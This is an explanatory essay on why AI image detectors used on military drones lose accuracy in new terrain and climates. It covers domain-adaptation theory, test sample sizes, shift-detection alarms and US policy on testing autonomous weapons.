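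The next step is a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which is a desert, like Fort Irwin. Schauer (2026), in *1st Armored Division support vital to Concept Focused Warfighting Experiment*, cites Yuma's advantages, including clear, stable air, an "extremely dry climate" and control over a large part of the radio spectrum. Those conditions make it easier to find out whether the software works with the aircraft and with other drones. But Yuma has little of the humidity, vegetation or snow that the software would have to handle elsewhere, so success there would be weak evidence that the Army can adapt it to a different climate. Scores from before and after an adaptation in Alaska or Hawaii, where Army units already fly drones, would be much more informative.

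## Testing before deployment and detecting failure in use

Before sending a detector from Yuma to Alaska, an army can try to estimate how much accuracy the detector will lose. Comparing unlabelled images from the two places is quick but gives little information about errors. The army can also label some Alaskan images and count the detector's mistakes on them. Monitoring a detector in use is difficult for the same reason, because software can detect that the images have changed but not whether the change affects accuracy.

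### A theoretical limit on error

There is a mathematical limit on how badly a model can do in a new theatre, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) traces to Ben-David and colleagues. For a model h, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the model's error rate in the old theatre, which an ordinary held-out test estimates, and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the new one. Two models of the same design may disagree at different rates in the two theatres, and half the distance d(S, T) is the largest such difference for any pair. Checking whether two models disagree doesn't require correct labels, so in principle unlabelled images are enough to estimate d.

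The last term, λ, concerns the best single model for both places, h*. It is the sum of that model's two error rates:

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

The limit holds because, in the new theatre, h can be wrong only on pictures where h* is also wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than in the old theatre. In the old theatre, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding this sum, ½d and h*'s error rate in the new theatre gives the limit.

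If a model is wrong on 5 per cent of desert pictures, ½d is 0.20 and λ is 0.04, the model will be wrong on at most 29 per cent of jungle pictures, though it might be wrong on only 6 per cent. This limit is usually too loose to help a commander. Large neural networks are so flexible that two of them could agree on every desert picture and disagree on nearly every jungle one, which would put ½d close to 1 and the limit above 100 per cent.

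The other obstacle is λ, the best achievable combined error, because calculating it requires the correct answers in the new theatre. If only one of two enemies uses good decoys, for example, no model can do well against both, so λ is large even if the pictures are identical and d is zero. Some methods try to reduce d by training a network to produce similar internal signals in both places, but this can increase λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which such a method left λ much higher than with an ordinary pretrained network, apparently because it had removed some of the information that separated the classes.

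### Measuring transfer distance

Cody and colleagues, funded by the US Navy, proposed a simpler measurement for defence use. They define transfer distance as any measure of the distance between the probability distributions of two learning problems, and suggest that operators use it to make "go, no go" decisions about a mission.

For their aircraft classifier, they trained a second network on images of Southern California to compress each picture into a list of numbers. They reduced each list to its two main directions of variation, grouped the pictures in batches of 100 and fitted a smooth distribution to each batch. They then compared batches by their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

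KL(P, Q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

which is zero when distributions P and Q are the same and has no upper limit. Two batches from Southern California were 5.60 apart on average, and a batch from the south was 5.97 from one from the north. The distance therefore rose by about 7 per cent, while the classifier's error rate rose from about 2 per cent to about 15. Cody and colleagues treat the small increase in distance as consistent with a slight drop in accuracy, but they also say that a 15 per cent error rate could count as failure in defence. An officer who saw only the two distances could not have known which to expect.

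They also found that misclassified pictures of northern aircraft were about twice as far from the southern pictures as correctly classified ones were (1.99 against 0.94). This is better evidence that distance is related to error, but they needed the correct labels to sort the pictures into the two groups.

A distance measure is more useful once somebody has calibrated it on many pairs of places where the loss in performance is already known. The comparison of countries by Zhang, Betti and colleagues comes closer to this, because their measure of image difference tracked the loss fairly closely. A force could use such a measure to decide which of three possible theatres most needs new training images, but not to predict whether recall there will be 80 per cent or 40.

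### How many local images a test needs

Suppose a force labels 100 local images and the model gets 60 right. The best estimate of its accuracy is 60 per cent, but another 100 images would probably give a different score. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of images. Here it is about 10 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and a margin of 3 points takes about 1,000.

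The formula assumes that every image is an independent test, which is wrong for images from the same flight, because they share the light, the weather, the camera angle and often the same vehicles. If each flight supplies k images, the whole set is worth

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent images, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how alike the results within a flight are. The table uses an illustrative value of 0.2 and a score of 60 per cent.

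| Images | Flights | Worth in independent images | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 556 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 48 | ±14 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | ±14 points |

Taking ten times as many pictures on the same ten flights barely improves a test. A tester with a fixed labelling budget therefore learns more by spreading it over as many days, routes and hours as possible.

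For recall, the sample size n is the number of real targets, not the number of images. If one image in ten contains a military vehicle, testers need about 10,000 images to get 1,000 vehicles, and they could need far more in a dense city.

An average over several terrains can hide poor performance in the one where a model will be used. Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of vehicles in desert and 30 per cent in jungle, and nine-tenths of the test vehicles were in desert. Its overall recall is 84 per cent, which would badly mislead a unit bound for the jungle. Reporting each terrain and season separately avoids this but requires more test targets. Four terrains in four seasons make 16 combinations, and measuring recall in each with a margin of error of 3 percentage points takes about 16,000 independent targets in total. With 100 targets per combination, the total is 1,600. That is enough to distinguish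 a recall of 90 per cent from one of 30 per cent, though not 60 from 55, and differences as large as the first should decide whether a model is deployed.

Two inexpensive additions would make the scores easier to interpret. Analysts could label the same pictures without the model's help, which would provide the human baseline that Maven's early team lacked. Testers could also blank out the vehicles and count how many the model still "recognises" from the surrounding ground alone.

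Retraining a model can require far fewer images than testing it. Atha and colleagues improved their driving model with ten local images, but a test on ten targets would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. A supplier that retrains a detector in a day may therefore not have had time to test whether the new version is better.

### Alarms for unfamiliar images

Safety engineers define in advance the conditions in which a system should work. Hodge and colleagues call these conditions the system's operational design domain, and any guarantee of safety applies only within it. Some of the limits are easy to monitor because a drone already records its height, camera angle, position and the date. If the developers tested a radar model only at angles between 30 and 45 degrees, a simple rule can warn the crew when the angle is 60 degrees.

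Other changes show up only in the pictures. A model may also fail inside its design domain, either because the training data had too few examples of some condition or because the model never learned from the examples it had. Software can look for unfamiliar pictures in three main ways:

- **Confidence scores.** The software flags a picture if the model's highest class score is low. This is almost free, but a classifier can be very confident about a vehicle that isn't on its list.
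- **Distance from the training data.** The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, z. The software measures how far z lies from the average μ of the training pictures, using the Mahalanobis distance √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)). The matrix Σ records how the training pictures vary, so a difference counts for more in a direction in which they hardly vary.
- **Batches.** The software collects a number of pictures and tests whether they could have come from the training distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a signal in the old and new pictures.

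A larger batch can reveal a smaller change. With n independent pictures and a large reference set, a gap of more than about 1.36/√n would occur by chance 5 per cent of the time. That threshold is 0.34 for 16 pictures and 0.17 for 64.

Almansour and Tonguz compared these approaches on civilian aerial images in November 2026. They used the scene-classification network that had lost the most accuracy on a new dataset. Each single-image method scored how unfamiliar each image was.

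| Method | Chance of rating a new picture as less familiar than an old one | Old pictures flagged when the method catches 95% of new ones | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 72% | 83% | 0.25 ms |
| Highest raw class score | 73% | 83% | 0.15 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 77% | 85% | 3.7 ms |

Guessing would score 50 per cent in the first column. Three newer methods did no better. A crew that set the alarm to catch nearly all unfamiliar pictures would also get false alarms on more than four in five familiar ones, and would probably switch it off.

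Testing images in batches of 16, 32 or 64 worked better, and detection generally improved with batch size. The Cramér–von Mises test had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance missed most small batches but improved with larger ones. The ranking of the tests changed with the network and the image collection, so a force would have to try several on its own images. The published detection rates also don't account for false alarms. They count only batches from the new collection, so a test that always raised the alarm would score 100 per cent.

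Batch tests took longer to compute, and the timings exclude the time needed to collect the pictures. At one picture a second, a batch of 64 takes about a minute to collect, which is quick enough to notice a change of season but too slow for a drone in the last 16 seconds of an attack. Video at 30 frames a second fills the batch in about 2 seconds, but a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would then raise a false alarm about every 43 seconds. Using consecutive frames increases the false-alarm rate further, because 64 similar pictures can look nothing like the training set as a whole.

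### Harmless alarms and silent failures

All these alarms detect changes in the pictures, but a commander needs to know whether the model's error rate has changed. Almansour and Tonguz's network was still right on 84 per cent of the new pictures, so a perfect shift detector that flagged every one of them would have raised most of its alarms over correct answers.

Cody and colleagues measured both kinds of change on a hydraulic actuator, a machine part that they damaged, took apart and rebuilt. They used the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. After the rebuild, the sensor readings had shifted by 0.41, but the relation between a reading and the part's condition by only 0.24. Some of the change in the readings made no practical difference to the diagnosis.

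The same experiment shows how a monitor can miss a serious failure. After the rebuild, readings from the healthy part shifted by 0.22 and those from the damaged part by 0.54, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to only slightly better than guessing. Almost all readings from a machine in service are healthy, so a monitor would have measured mainly the smaller shift.

Drone video has a similar imbalance, because most frames contain no tank. If the enemy starts using a new camouflage net, only a few pixels change in a few frames, so the batch statistics may hardly change while the detector misses most of the tanks. The pictures don't change at all if the enemy uses decoys that look exactly like tanks.

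The most direct way to find targets the detector missed is for analysts to label a random sample of recent images, including those in which the detector found nothing. Alarms for data shift cannot count these misses. Labeling is slow when targets are rare, and the analysts will miss some vehicles too.

### What the US National Academies found

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report on testing Air Force AI, concludes that models cannot robustly detect data from outside their training distribution. It also warns that many shifts in the data happen slowly, as when dirt builds up on a sensor or a landscape changes in satellite images, and that even a sensor software update can cause a shift.

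According to the report, a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in such weather. That is too strong as a general rule, because the loss of accuracy varies so much between models and tasks, but it is a sensible assumption until somebody has tested the model in the cold.

The report recommends testing the model and using separate software to monitor its performance while it runs. Tests on held-out data can reveal some weaknesses, and operational tests can identify environmental effects that require retraining. To test the monitoring software, evaluators would deliberately make the model fail, for example by simulating an attack on its training data, and check whether the software detects the failure. An army could test for a change of theatre in the same way, by feeding jungle video to a model trained on desert footage and measuring how long the software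 takes to raise an alarm.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the January 2023 version, which sets testing requirements and says that people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts operating in unintended ways. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before it is developed and deployed, unless it meets specific exemptions, according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme.

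The directive makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for judging whether weapons under that office's oversight have met rigorous standards in "realistic operational conditions", including likely enemy action. That wording could be used to argue for tests in each new theatre, but it doesn't clearly require them, because tests on a desert range would be realistic for a weapon expected to be used in a desert. The directive governs weapons, so it may not cover a detector that only draws boxes around objects for an analyst.

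In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline for the update in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules in late 2026.

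Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, giving the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would also write into law the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

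Lawyers review new weapons separately. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The words "some or all" matter for a trained model because a weapon that reliably distinguishes tanks from lorries in open desert might be lawful there but indiscriminate in a crowded city. Lawyers therefore need test scores for each setting where commanders plan to use the weapon.

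International rules may not require such evidence. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that in September 2026 the two countries got requirements for weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably" removed from a draft UN text.

### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

The Pentagon has reduced its testing staff while asking for faster approvals. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its earlier size. The division that helps projects follow the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI has ten authorised posts. By February 2026 it had filled three of them and was unlikely to fill the rest, according to an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

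KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although the guidelines encourage it. A force that doesn't monitor a model cannot learn much from using it. The sample is small, however, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

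The GAO also wants some testing to move faster. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that it made 13 recommendations for updating test policy so that troops get weapons sooner. Hegseth went further in September 2026 with a memo on systems that shoot down or disable drones, which he reissued as a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. As first announced, it had these terms:

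| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Delay | Officials must treat it as an operational risk |
| Legal review of weapons | Generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information |
| Request with no answer after 30 days | The requester must notify Hegseth's office |
| Earlier tests and approvals | Officials must use relevant ones to speed up comparable decisions |
| Repeated safety reviews | None for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk |
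| Interim approval | Available when testing supports a low or manageable risk |

Hegseth's memo on counter-UAS employment does not authorise compromises to safety, according to the announcement carried by the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials can reuse results from another service or agency if the commander faces the same threat.

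Reusing old test results may be reasonable for a radar that measures speed and distance, but for a trained detector, a drone against snow is a different test from the same drone against desert sky. A new theatre should count as a material change, though an official with 30 days to answer has a strong incentive to decide that it doesn't.

Hegseth followed this with Project Agincourt, a plan for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office leading it will develop a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate proposal would give a similar command authority over operational tests, so the command could judge whether a system it wanted was ready.

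### Fielding quickly or testing first

The best argument for fielding quickly is that people can also die because of delay. A base that waits six months for a better counter-drone system must face drones in the meantime with what it already has. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though the doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

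Supporters of rapid deployment can also point out that no test range reproduces a war. Testers at Yuma cannot photograph camouflage that will first appear next year, and the most relevant training images come from the fighting itself. Maven improved after its developers gave it to users in Somalia and collected new images in Ukraine. If they had waited for good scores in every environment, they might still not have deployed it by 2022.

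In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego raises the opposing concern, warning that rapidly rewriting Directive 3000.09 could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He asks what would offset those risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. Civilians run the greatest risk in a city, where most of a detector's bounding boxes can be wrong, and they would be harmed by the mistakes from which the force learned.

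Learning in use also depends on noticing errors. A counter-drone crew quickly learns that its system has missed a drone, because the drone hits the base. Users of a target recogniser get far less feedback, and may even record a mistaken strike as a success. The case for deploying quickly is therefore fairly strong for defending a base far from civilian aircraft, but weak for choosing targets in a city.

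Much of the disagreement would matter less if forces deployed systems before giving them authority to act. A unit could run a detector in the new theatre for its first few weeks without letting it influence strikes, while analysts labelled a random sample of images from many flights. They could then use separate sets of those images for testing and retraining. The Pentagon's interim approvals could support this if each one named the terrain and season in which the system had passed testing, and expired when the unit moved.
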